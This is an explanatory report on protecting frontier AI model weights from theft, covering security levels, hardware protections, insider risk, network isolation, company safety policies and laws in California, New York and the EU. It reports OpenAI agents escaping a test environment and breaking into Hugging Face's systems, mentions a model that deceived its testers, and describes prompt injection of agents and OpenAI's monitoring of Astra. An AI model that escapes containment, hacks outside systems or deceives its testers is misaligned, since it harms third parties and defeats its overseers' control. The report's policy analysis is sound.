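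These results are good against a thief who knows the model's architecture and tries every order of the pages. A cleverer thief might instead look for statistical clues about which pages belong together. The researchers tested a second attack, which spies on data travelling to the accelerators, only by imitating the spying device in software. They also say they aim to make theft harder rather than impossible, since someone with unlimited physical access to the hardware can always recover some of the data.

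CloakLM is mainly useful to a developer that rents machines in someone else's data centre and is worried about other customers there. It depends on the server being trustworthy, because the server must keep a record of where every page is stored. An intruder who takes over the server can use that record to reassemble the model.

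## Why can cybersecurity not guarantee that weights stay put?

Every protection for weights fails under some condition. CloakLM, for example, fails once an intruder controls the server. RAND treats its categories of attack as separate routes to the weights, so defenses against hackers don't stop a bribed engineer or a burglar. Because a thief needs only one route, the developer has to block all of them for as long as the weights are worth stealing.

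Organisations with far more experience of espionage than any AI company have suffered severe breaches. RAND's examples include several US intelligence agencies, the Iranian nuclear programme, Google and Microsoft. The list is one-sided, since the attacks that good security stopped rarely make the news. But it suggests that a large budget and a strong motive aren't enough to prevent a breach.

### A model has to be usable

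Weights would be safest on an encrypted drive in a vault, with the key split among several people. A developer could store a shelved model this way. But most unreleased models are still being trained, tested or used by staff, and the chips need the weights in readable form during that work.

Gekker and colleagues argue that only hardware protection, meaning confidential computing, can close this gap. Today's hardware closes it only partly. In the first draft of the SL5 Task Force's *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) write that the features that isolate memory and check code on Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators depend on a protected area of the server's main processor. An attacker who defeats that processor may therefore get past the accelerator's protection too. They also note that chipmakers exclude physical attacks from the threats their products are supposed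 to withstand.

Another weakness is that the hardware approves programs one at a time. One approved program may read the weights to compute with them, and another may send results out of the machine. Each is harmless alone, but a thief might be able to steal the weights by combining them. The draft calls this a composition attack and says that current products have no mechanism against it.

Thiergart and colleagues see two possible remedies. One is a research design called Ascend-CC, which removes the main processor from the trusted part of the system and verifies both the tasks and their order. Alternatively, the developer could run only a small set of programs that engineers have shown cannot leak data in any combination. This second approach needs no help from chipmakers, but it may make the developer's own software more complicated. New security features take years to get into chips,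 so a developer that wants them by 2029 has to persuade the manufacturers now.

A usable model also has to send out its answers, so an upload limit can restrict outgoing data but not block it entirely. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) found that thieves could compress weights much further than developers normally do, which makes upload limits less effective. However, the study's main tests used small models of 1.5 and 7 billion weights.

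### Machines and suppliers

Even if only 20 people can copy the weights, many more maintain the software and machines around them. Nevo, the lead author of RAND's study, writes in the policy essay *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that a leading AI company may have up to billions of lines of code. That is too much code for people to check by hand.

Widely used software has flaws even when many experts examine it. RAND counts almost 30,000 critical vulnerabilities reported over a decade across all kinds of products, or about eight a day. OpenSSL, which much of the internet relies on for encryption, had 21 high-severity flaws in nine years. A developer can install patches quickly, but there is no patch for a flaw that only the attacker knows about.

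A typical data-centre server contains a small second computer, or controller, with its own built-in software, that lets technicians restart or repair the server remotely. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* recommends treating the network that connects these controllers as one of the most sensitive in the building, and vetting the companies that supply their software.

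Installing updates promptly can also let attackers in. In 2020, hackers whom the US government links to Russian intelligence hid malicious code in an update from SolarWinds, a maker of network management software. Up to 18,000 customers installed it, including several US government departments. They were following standard security advice to install updates from trusted suppliers.

The SL5 Task Force proposes a design that reduces how much hardware and software must be trusted. Machines with direct access to the weights would run as little software as possible, and every program would have to be tested and digitally signed first. Connections between buildings would pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that one sabotaged device would not expose the traffic. Duplication is much harder for AI accelerators, because only a handful of companies design chips that can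 run a frontier model, and those chips have to read the weights.

### Insiders under pressure

RAND's experts disagreed about many kinds of attack but generally agreed that insiders are a significant danger. Spies can bribe or threaten an employee, or get their own candidate hired. They can also pressure the company itself, for example through an investor. A background check covers a person's past, so it won't reveal that someone will later threaten their family.

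The draft SL5 standard sorts staff into five tiers. Employees in the top two tiers are interviewed, and so are people who know them. Only top-tier staff may enter the protected rooms without an escort, and they must go in pairs. Thiergart and colleagues consider this the closest a private company can get to a government security clearance, but they don't know whether it is enough. Companies may also need classified government contracts, shared intelligence or new laws. Government clearances don't always prevent theft either. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor with a clearance, took a large number of secret documents from the National Security Agency.

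A rule that two people must approve every sensitive action should make bribery harder. How much harder depends on how many people have access. Suppose that a spy agency could recruit any given employee with a probability of 2%, independently of the others. With n employees, the chance that it could recruit at least one is

1 − 0.98ⁿ,

and the chance that it could recruit at least two is

1 − 0.98ⁿ − n × 0.02 × 0.98ⁿ⁻¹.

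| People with access | At least one recruit | At least two recruits |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 1.6% |
| 30 | 45% | 12% |
| 300 | 99.8% | 98% |

The 2% is invented, and the spies would still have to find the right people without alarming anyone else. But the pattern supports the experts who told RAND that the number of people with access must fall to the low tens. Requiring a second approval cuts the risk by more than 90% when ten people have access, but makes almost no difference when 300 people can all approve one another's requests.

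### Physical force

RAND's list of attacks includes armed break-ins and military takeovers. Network defences cannot stop soldiers, and the guards at a commercial data centre are not there to fight an army. RAND mostly assumes that a foreign state would work in secret, but it warns that companies will have a much harder time protecting weights in countries whose intelligence services use state power against targets at home. An American developer that rents a data centre in such a country presumably takes on the same risk.

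A government can also compel a company without violence. When the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users in June 2026, the company complied the same day. The order concerned access, not the weights, but a company probably could not refuse for long if its own government demanded the weights.

Defenders have some good protections against the more violent scenarios. An armed raid on another country's data centre could start a war, and everyone would know who had the weights. The raiders also might not get a usable copy, because encrypted weights on a stolen server are useless without the key. They would have to capture the key too, or someone who could use it. RAND's measures for SL5 therefore include personal protection for executives and for staff who handle sensitive material.

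The experts in Gekker and colleagues' study ranked a national strategy to deter foreign states from stealing or sabotaging AI as the most important measure, above every technical one. A company can't threaten a foreign state with sanctions, so this protection has to come from a government.

### The price of isolation

Cutting the weights off from the internet would stop many attacks. The SL5 Task Force wants the network for developing and training protected models to have no outside connection. The machines that hold the weights would sit in still more isolated "weight enclaves" within that network, each contained in one building. Staff would move any large amount of data between enclaves on encrypted drives.

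This could rule out training a model across several sites. During training, groups of chips constantly exchange corrections to the weights. Two sites exchanging them every ten seconds would do so 8,640 times a day, while a courier with a drive might manage one or two trips. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that some kinds of training might work with one exchange a day. They also leave open whether an encrypted long-distance connection could withstand a state's attack. If it could, developers might not need the courier.

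Isolation also slows ordinary work. Under RAND's SL5 measures, security takes priority even during an emergency, and engineers may not connect an outside device to diagnose a critical fault. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed most about measures like this, which hurt productivity and collaboration. Their estimates of the drawbacks and benefits differed widely.

An isolated network is not completely safe either. Around 2010 a malicious program called Stuxnet, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site even though the machines had no internet connection. The program probably arrived on a USB drive. RAND's list for SL5 includes "strict limitation of external connections to the completely isolated network", so some connections would apparently remain.

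Developers can do much of the preparation without slowing anyone down. *Things I'd suggest to an AI lab CISO*, a forum post addressed to heads of security, suggests, for example, laying extra network cables without using them yet and recording, with employees' consent, which websites they need for their work. The SL5 Task Force similarly wants companies to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. It also expects isolation to become less costly commercially, because more of the value of a model that automates AI research would come from its use inside the company than from customers.

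None of this helps with a model that the company also sells. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have the same weights, so Anthropic can't keep Mythos 5's weights on an isolated network while offering Fable 5 to the public over the internet. Until someone builds the secure weight module that RAND proposed, a developer that wants SL5 protection for a dangerous model probably has to keep those weights out of its products.

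### When could SL5 be ready?

In 2024 RAND thought that SL5 might be about five years away, even with government help. Models connected to the internet were the hardest to secure, and no company could use standard products and practices to defend them against a determined and capable state.

In 2026, Gekker and colleagues estimated that AI companies could reach SL3 in about one year and SL4 in two to three years with private money, but that SL5 would take at least five years and active government support. That puts SL5 in 2031 or later, compared with about 2029 in RAND's earlier estimate. Either little of the work has happened since RAND's estimate, or that estimate was too optimistic.

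Nevo writes that no existing facility can both make full use of frontier models and defend them against the top operations of the most capable states. He thinks that secure data centres would cost tens of billions of dollars and that nobody is likely to build them without the US government. He suggests starting with small pilot sites that can run models but not train them. Such a site could also serve as an emergency shelter for a model found to be dangerous only after training, such as one its developer decides to withhold. It would not protect the weights during earlier training and testing.

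The SL5 Task Force is more hopeful and aims to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, if companies start now on buildings, chips and other things that take years. But according to the project's own web page, the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, SL5 will probably not arrive before AI can automate AI research if the current path continues. According to the draft standard, OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028.

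Some of these people have reason to present the job as urgent but possible. Gekker and two of his co-authors work for the security firm Irregular, and the task force exists to promote SL5. Still, nobody seems to have published a detailed case that SL5 is nearly finished, and the task force's draft leaves basic questions about vetting and long-distance networks unanswered.

The current level of protection is also uncertain. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter article, puts frontier developers at about SL3, slightly higher than Thiergart's 2025 guess. If that estimate is right, they have defences against criminals and insiders but not against the more capable state operations. On any of these timetables, developers will train several more generations of models before they can protect one at SL5.

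### How small risks add up

A developer might reasonably accept a small yearly chance of theft. But several companies have frontier models, and a single theft can be enough to put a dangerous model in the wrong hands. If each of n developers has the same chance p of a theft each year, the chance of at least one theft in t years is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ ˣ ᵗ.

For five developers over three years, the exponent is 15. A yearly chance of 5% gives

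1 − 0.95¹⁵ ≈ 54%,

and a yearly chance of 1% gives

1 − 0.99¹⁵ ≈ 14%.

These figures are illustrative, since nobody knows the real chances. To keep the total three-year chance of a theft below 5%, each developer would have to limit its yearly chance to about 0.34%, or roughly one theft in 290 years. No company could confirm from experience that its security was that good.

One careless company can undo the work of the others. Suppose that four developers have a yearly chance of 1% and the fifth has one of 20%. The total is then

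1 − 0.99¹² × 0.80³ ≈ 55%,

about the same as if all five were at 5%. The harm would be smaller if the careless company also had the weakest model, but weak security and a weak model don't necessarily go together.

The calculation assumes that thefts are independent. In practice, developers buy the same chips and use some of the same cloud companies, so one hidden flaw might expose several of them together. For the same yearly chances, that would make at least one theft somewhat less likely than the formula gives, but multiple thefts more likely. A thief who already had one good model might also leave the other companies alone.

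### AI on both sides

The yearly chance of a theft will change as AI improves. In simulations by AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 could sometimes complete an attack on a small, poorly secured network by itself. But the simulations start with the attacker already inside the network, so they don't measure how well a model would break in. The simulated networks are also much simpler than a frontier developer's systems.

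Attackers who can't get the newest model may not have to wait long for an open-weight model of similar ability. AISI found that DeepSeek's open-weight V4-Pro was comparable to Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released five months earlier. In AISI's 2025 tests, open models had been six to ten months behind. AISI cautions that this doesn't show whether open models will match more recent jumps in capability, such as Mythos Preview's.

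In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents escaped the test environment during a test of their hacking abilities and broke into Hugging Face's systems. About a week after the attack ended, OpenAI worked out that its agents were probably responsible. Outsiders didn't direct the agents, so this was not the kind of theft that worries developers most. But anyone who ran similar agents without safeguards could presumably direct them to attack an AI company. The breach is weaker evidence of how well a developer's weights would be protected, because Hugging Face's business is sharing files and a weight store should be far harder to reach.

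Outsiders could also manipulate a developer's AI agents by planting text in material the agents read. These agents may have insider access to code and internal systems, and they read a lot of material from outside the company. The draft SL5 standard requires developers to hold outside data in a separate area until software and people have checked it, but it also states that the best available methods do not reliably catch a sophisticated attacker.

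Defenders can use the same abilities. Software owners can use a model to find flaws in their code and then repair them, and Anthropic gave its Glasswing partners access to Mythos Preview for this purpose. AI can also monitor a network for unusual activity on a scale that human analysts can't match. Nevo cites a survey in which the share of companies with AI-based security management rose from 17% in May 2023 to 55% in August 2024. DARPA, the US military's research agency, has a programme to automatically translate old C code into Rust, a language that prevents many common memory errors. Nevo wants DARPA to expand this work and to develop ways of proving mathematically that a program behaves as it should.

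He still worries that attackers will benefit first. Attackers can try a new tool the day it appears, while defenders have to evaluate it, get approval, check that each repair doesn't break something else, and install the repair everywhere. Gekker and colleagues add that AI now writes a lot of code and may be spreading insecure habits faster than people can review it.

A frontier developer has an advantage over most defenders because it can use an unreleased model to search its own systems for flaws while outsiders still have weaker tools. Over several years, this might make the software around the weights much harder to break into. It would do far less to prevent bribery, threats, sabotaged chips or a government order, so a thief who found the software too difficult could try one of those.

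### The case for imperfect security

Manufacturers rate safes by how many minutes they withstand a burglar with good tools. A safe only has to hold until the police arrive, or cost more to open than its contents are worth. Someone who defends today's approach to securing weights could argue that security likewise doesn't have to be perfect if it makes theft too expensive for most attackers and holds for as long as the secret matters.

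The point about price is correct for most of the people who might want a model. Good protection at SL3 should exclude amateurs and most criminal groups, who can make money more easily elsewhere. It may even work against some states. Suppose that a stolen model would be worth $3 billion to a government and that the operation would cost $1 billion. With a 50% chance of success, the expected gain is

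0.5 × $3 billion = $1.5 billion,

and the theft is worth attempting. If better security cuts the chance to 20%, the expected gain is only $600 million, and the government would do better to spend the money on its own AI research. The defences would still fail one time in five, but nobody would have a reason to try.

RAND gives a reason to doubt that the most capable states face such high costs. They have already paid for their hackers, tools and listening posts, and can reuse them against new targets. RAND cites press reports that US spy agencies carried out 231 offensive cyber operations in 2011, and a statement by the head of the FBI implying that China had more than 175,000 hackers. If one more operation cost an extra $100 million, a 20% chance of gaining $3 billion would be well worth the money.

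A model loses much of its value to a thief within months, as competitors catch up, but this limits the risk only for that one model. If a developer's yearly chance of theft is 5% and the model matters for half a year, the chance of losing it in that time is about 2.5%. By then the developer will be training the next model, and the thief can try again. According to RAND, most of the best-equipped hacking groups stay in a network for years before anyone discovers them, so an intruder who misses one model can wait for its successor.

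Imperfect security is a reasonable defence against criminals, but a less reliable one against a patient state. Delaying a theft also helps more with some models than with others. If a model is dangerous because it can hack, six months of secrecy give its developer and partners time to repair the software that a thief would attack. But six months would probably not be enough to develop and distribute a vaccine against a new biological weapon that a model could help a state to develop.

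## Who decides how much security is enough?

In the United States, developers mostly decide how well to protect their models' weights. They choose which attackers to plan for, how much to spend and when to slow down until their defences are ready. A few recent laws make developers publish some of these decisions, and the European Union requires more of them.

### Why a developer might spend too little

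A developer whose model weights are stolen bears only part of the damage. Its competitors may catch up and its investors may lose confidence, but if the thief uses the model to attack a hospital, the hospital and its patients bear that harm. Economists call harm that falls on others an externality. Because of it, a security measure that is worthwhile for society as a whole can look like a waste of money to the developer.

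Suppose that a security measure costs $100 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a theft from 5% to 1%. A theft would cost the developer $1 billion and everyone else $10 billion. The measure then saves the developer an average of

(5% − 1%) × $1 billion = $40 million a year,

which is less than it costs. Counting everyone's losses, it saves

(5% − 1%) × ($1 billion + $10 billion) = $440 million a year,

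more than four times its cost. These figures are invented, but they show how a sensible company could turn down a measure that society should want.

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND study (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), also gives the argument against government involvement. Developers already have commercial and reputational reasons to protect their intellectual property, and many have the money and expertise to do it. In the example, a developer would buy the measure without being legally required to if a theft would cost it more than $2.5 billion. The leading developers are worth hundreds of billions of dollars, so a loss of that size is easy to imagine.

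How much a developer would lose depends on the thief, though. A competitor could use stolen weights to take the developer's customers, but an intelligence service that used them in secret would take none, and the developer might never find out. The commercial incentive to prevent theft is therefore weakest against the thieves who are hardest to stop. It may also be weak for a model that the developer has shelved and doesn't expect to earn money from.

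Security also takes time. Two competing developers can each spend three months securing their weights without either falling behind, but if only one does, the other gains a three-month lead. Mitch and colleagues think this may discourage companies from investing in security when they believe their competitors aren't doing so. A company that invests anyway also gets less safety for its money, because a thief can steal a similar model from a competitor that hasn't.

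Lawsuits could in principle make a developer pay for the harm that a stolen model causes to others. But a victim would have to prove that the attacker used the stolen model, and the damage could exceed what the company can pay.

### What the companies have promised

Several developers have published policies that link security to what their models can do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* explains that the company's original policy, from September 2023, consisted of if-then commitments. If a model passed a certain level of ability, for example in the biology needed for weapons, the company would introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and against theft of the weights.

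Anthropic first applied the stricter safeguards, called ASL-3, when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company started preparing the safeguards before any of its models required them. But eight days before the release, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer had to cover sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a state. The change may have been realistic, but it shows how easily a company can adjust its own standards.

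Anthropic had also promised to pause training if a model's abilities outgrew the company's ability to control them. It withdrew that promise in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). In its new policy, Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the result could be "a world that is less safe".

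Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now relies on a roadmap of safety goals and on risk reports, some of which outsiders review. A separate appendix lists commitments that relate to competitors. Since April, according to Anthropic's changelog, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, has been able to request an outside review of a risk report and has had to approve the reviewers. A critical review could embarrass the company but would not automatically stop any work.

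OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) also uses the if-then form. It sets "High" and "Critical" levels of ability in biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. The policy addresses severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

OpenAI requires security controls for a model at the High level, such as encryption, strict limits on access, round-the-clock monitoring and regular outside audits. The list doesn't specify how strong an attacker these controls should withstand. At the Critical level, OpenAI's rules require it to "halt further development" until it has specified what protection would be adequate.

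Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses RAND's scale of security levels. The September 2025 version compares with OpenAI's policy roughly as follows:

| What the model can do | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with limited training to make known biological or chemical weapons | High: the listed security controls | SL2 |
| Substantially help with serious cyberattacks | High: the listed security controls | SL2 |
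| Substantially speed up AI research | High: the listed security controls | SL3 |
| Fully automate AI research | Critical: halt development until a standard exists | SL4 |

SL2 is a surprisingly low recommendation for a model that can help make biological weapons, because it is meant to stop lone professionals, not criminal groups. Google DeepMind presents its levels as recommendations for the whole industry and argues that they protect society only if all the relevant developers adopt similar ones. Under the first version of its framework, from 2024, the company would pause development or deployment, or add checks, if the protection was not ready in time. Under the 2025 version, the company draws up a response plan when a model nears a threshold. Mitch and colleagues report that Google strengthened its security when a Gemini model approached the threshold for cyberattacks.

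All three companies leave themselves room to respond to competitors. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened, announce the change and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. Its safeguards must also remain stronger than the competitor's.

OpenAI's leaders also make the final decisions under its policy. An internal safety group advises them but cannot block their decisions. The board can reverse those decisions.

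### How OpenAI paused work on Astra

In August 2026, OpenAI had to decide what to do about a model that might have reached the Critical level. It was already tightening security because its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. Immediately after the break-in, it stopped using frontier models in research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more restricted way of running code, then checked each kind of work before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model's successful attempts at tasks) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release.

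On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical hacking abilities in Astra. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company was introducing isolated test environments, tighter limits on networks and tools, more monitoring, and stronger protection and encryption of the weights. It paused all internal work on Astra that did not yet meet these requirements. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the US government voluntarily.

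Work that met the requirements could continue. By 18 August, some of Astra's training and testing had qualified, but a significant amount was still on hold, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company was moving safety research to the new environments first. It was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it tested the safeguards on smaller runs.

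The new monitoring covered every use of Astra with tools. Detectors checked the model's internal activity at each token and passed anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If the investigators found a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff had 30 minutes to confirm it was a false alarm. If they couldn't, they were expected to stop the work.

OpenAI estimated that monitoring took about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. The company also reported "great cost and delays" from making its research systems more secure.

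OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August, three weeks after announcing the pause. On 1 September, it confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level. In expert-led tests, the model had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and used them to run commands on the computer. OpenAI now considered its safeguards good enough to release the model.

It is hard to tell whether OpenAI followed its own rule to halt development until it had specified a Critical standard. Some development continued, which the rule would allow if the August requirements were that standard. However, OpenAI wrote those requirements while applying them and decided which work met them. The 2025 policy also said the company expected to update it before any model became Critical. But when OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the policy, as reported in Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety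 rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), it already suspected that Astra had reached that level.

Still, OpenAI accepted several weeks of delay despite heavy competitive pressure, and no law required it to. It designed most of the new controls to contain the model itself, but cutting research machines off from the internet also makes it harder for a thief to copy weights off them.

OpenAI has since made such decisions routine. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a safety review that a model must pass before moving from research to internal use, and another before public release. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, also from OpenAI, goes further and argues that developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Some researchers want a regulator to grant a similar permission to train, whereas OpenAI grants it to itself.

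The company says its unilateral pauses put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it didn't know whether other developers applied comparable standards, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report. Anthropic told TechCrunch that it had delayed the first phase of training for new frontier models by six weeks, for reasons unrelated to any security incident.

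### What the law requires

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), the framework must describe "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer". This covers transfers by people inside the company as well as outsiders. The framework must also explain how the company assesses risks before it uses a model extensively in-house, so a developer can't avoid the law by never releasing the model.

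But SB 53 doesn't set a minimum level of security. A company has to describe its practices and follow them, and the state can seek up to $1 million for each violation. This gives companies a reason to make few promises and keep them vague, so that they are hard to break. A $1 million fine would also make little difference to a developer deciding whether to spend $100 million, as in the earlier example.

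The framework duty applies only to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so a start-up with one extremely capable model and few customers would be exempt.

The reporting rule in *California SB 53* (2025) has a larger gap. Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days, but the theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied an unreleased model and used it quietly for espionage, the developer would not have to report the theft under this part of the law. A warning would be of little use by the time someone had been hurt and investigators had traced the injury to the stolen model.

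ZwillGen, another law firm, explains that large developers must separately send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. These summaries might reveal weak security before a theft, but they rely on the developers' own assessments.

The European Union goes further than this. Its AI Act requires companies that sell the most capable general-purpose models in the EU to protect the models and their physical infrastructure adequately. A code of practice spells out what adequate protection involves, and companies can sign it to help show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, but Meta has refused.

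Under the code, a company must keep a register of every device and location where it stores weights, encrypt the weights, and check the backgrounds of people who could get access to unreleased ones. Outside experts must test its security. These duties last until the company publishes the weights or securely deletes them, even if it withdraws the model from sale. Each company still chooses which attackers its security should withstand, but they must at least include insiders and outsiders who don't work for a state.

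A company that has signed the code must report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights, within five days of learning about it, even if no one has been hurt. This requirement may not cover a model that a company uses solely for its own research and never puts on the market, because the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research and development before they go on the market.

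New York's RAISE Act largely follows California's approach, with a shorter reporting deadline and a new state office to oversee developers.

| | EU AI Act and code of practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it cover models before release? | Yes, if the company means to sell them in the EU; purely internal research models may be exempt | Yes, through the published framework | Largely as in California |
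| Who checks? | The EU's AI Office, which can demand documents and access to the model; outside experts test security under the code | No routine inspections; the attorney general can sue | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services |
| Reporting deadline | Five days for a theft of weights, under the code | 15 days, but for a theft only if it causes death or injury | 72 hours for a safety incident |
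| When does it apply? | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 |

Most frontier developers operate in all three places. OpenAI (2026) explains in one document how it meets both the Californian and the European rules. A single security system for the weights is easier to run than several, so the strictest rule may affect what a company does elsewhere.

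States can also use older laws. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, accusing it of creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's unfair competition law. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the attack one of 80 known incidents and blamed a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major developer has identified.

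California is seeking a penalty of $2,500 per violation, according to *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (Bonk, 2026). If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be $200,000, but it could count them differently. An order to change how OpenAI tests models could be far more expensive. If California wins, a company that loses its weights through poor security might face a similar claim, although this case isn't about stolen weights.

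The main federal agreement is voluntary. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for internal controls and outside auditors, but a company that breaks it faces no legal penalty.

OpenAI has since given four outside organisations access to its models and internal systems, partly to meet its commitments under the accord. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, they will study whether models secretly work against their developers, whether monitoring would catch this, and what OpenAI's own tests miss. None of this work tests whether a thief could steal the weights. The assessors may also receive checkpoints and source code, depending on the task, so OpenAI now has to protect those from more people.

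In August, the Trump administration was also developing a process for evaluating models before release. Axios reported that companies still didn't know how long a review would take or who would have access to their models. Like a deployment licence, these evaluations would come too late to protect a model during training.

Around the beginning of December, companies were still proposing what national rules should contain. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, presented ideas for laws on the pace of frontier development. A few hours later, OpenAI's leaders proposed common standards that would require companies to show they had adequate safeguards before their models passed set levels of ability. InfoCom notes that OpenAI left open how to enforce these limits. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October, had already asked governments to require developers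 to secure the systems they control.

### What makes security rules work

Other industries have faced the same problem. Mitch and colleagues compared American security rules for nuclear plants, chemical facilities, electricity networks, health data, payment cards and government contractors, and interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity. In each industry they compared, officials or the companies themselves had decided that market forces alone would not produce enough protection.

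According to the study, effective rules depend on clear requirements, an organisation with enough authority and expertise, a way to check compliance, and consequences for failure. When one of these is weak, more companies fail to comply.

Regulators need legal authority to enforce security rules. The US government had rules to stop terrorists from stealing or sabotaging dangerous chemicals, but inspectors could no longer enforce them after Congress let the programme's legal authority expire in July 2023.

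The record of defence contractors shows why security promises need checking. For years, most contractors vouched for their own compliance with the Pentagon's cybersecurity requirements, but many had not met them. The Pentagon has begun to require outside assessments for some contracts. SB 53 also relies heavily on trust, since no inspector visits a developer to check whether it protects its weights as promised.

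Mitch and colleagues also warn against rules that are too strict. Small companies might be unable to afford them, and American developers could lose ground to foreign competitors with fewer obligations. The study therefore recommends matching the requirements to the danger and consulting the industry. It compares four approaches:

| Approach | Who has to take part | Expected security | Burden on companies |
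|---|---|---|---|
| Standards set and enforced by the government | Every developer of high-risk models | High | Heavy |
| Security approval for selling to the federal government | Developers that want federal customers | Medium | Moderate |
| Certification run by the industry | Developers that volunteer | Medium to low | Light |
| Self-regulation with government help | Nobody | Low | Light |

These ratings are the researchers' judgements, since nobody has tried all four approaches on AI developers. The researchers don't say which is best. The choice depends on how much danger a government expects from frontier AI, and there is little experience to go on. For unreleased models with strong hacking or biological abilities, only the first approach covers a developer that doesn't want to take part. Under the second, a company could avoid the requirements by giving up federal customers, and the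 last two depend entirely on its goodwill.

Governments can enforce security standards before a disaster, not only impose fines after one. In the study's example of the first approach, developers would submit security plans and face inspections, and government hackers would test their defences. A regulator could order repairs, raise penalties in steps and suspend operations. The power to suspend is probably the most useful against underinvestment, because it would delay a developer that had cut corners on security to save time.

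Nuclear regulation also offers a way to divide security work between companies and the state. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission defines the attackers that a power plant must be able to repel, and mock attackers regularly test the guards. But plants do not have to defend against attacks by an enemy government, because the United States treats that defense as its own responsibility. Mitch and colleagues' version of government standards for AI would include protection against states. If companies had to provide all of that protection, they would be doing a job that nuclear plants leave to the government.

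## What can limit the harm if security fails?

Developers are training models that they probably can't yet protect against the most capable states. Measures other than security can reduce the harm from a theft. Some leave less to steal or make a stolen model harder to use. Others punish the thief or protect the people and systems that the thief would attack.

### Postponing and deleting

A developer could put off training a dangerous model until its security can protect the weights. This would work against hackers, insiders and spies, because there would be no model to steal.

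The length of the delay depends on how much protection the developer waits for. Gekker and colleagues estimate that waiting for SL4 would take two to three years and waiting for SL5 at least five. OpenAI's pause in August 2026 lasted three weeks. A developer that waited five years on its own would probably go out of business, and in the meantime a competitor could train a similarly dangerous model and keep its weights on less secure machines.

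It is also hard to know which models to postpone. Fist, Depp and Withers (2023) wrote in *Response to OSTP "National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence Request for Information"*, a submission to the White House, that there was no reliable way to predict from the plans for a model whether it would have dangerous abilities. They suggested using computing power as a rough guide, but it becomes less accurate as training methods improve. A developer can limit the disruption by postponing only the riskiest stage. OpenAI held back its largest reinforcement learning run while smaller ones continued, so a thief who broke in then would have missed whatever the large run later added.

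A government could delay a dangerous model. Transformer reports that the Frontier Act, a bill two US House members introduced in July 2026, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, internal use or release of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. But officials would probably recognise such a risk only late in training or afterwards, and a suspension would not make the weights harder to steal.

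Deleting a shelved model would limit the harm from a later breach, but developers keep many checkpoints and backups, and finding them all is difficult. The practical method is to encrypt every copy from the start and later destroy the keys, which makes all the encrypted copies useless at once. This doesn't affect any copy stored without encryption.

In November 2025, Anthropic committed to keep, rather than delete, the weights of every model it releases publicly, and of every later model it uses heavily inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons included research on past models, the attachment some users feel to them, and the possibility that the models have interests that matter. OpenAI may also keep the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, to train it further.

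A shelved model can be useful because something is wrong with it. Researchers who want to know why GPT-6.1 Astra deceived its testers have to be able to run it. After an incident, investigators may want to see what the model does when put in the same situation again. A company that deletes a model during a lawsuit about it may be destroying evidence. If a suspicious file turns up, the developer also needs the original model to compare it with.

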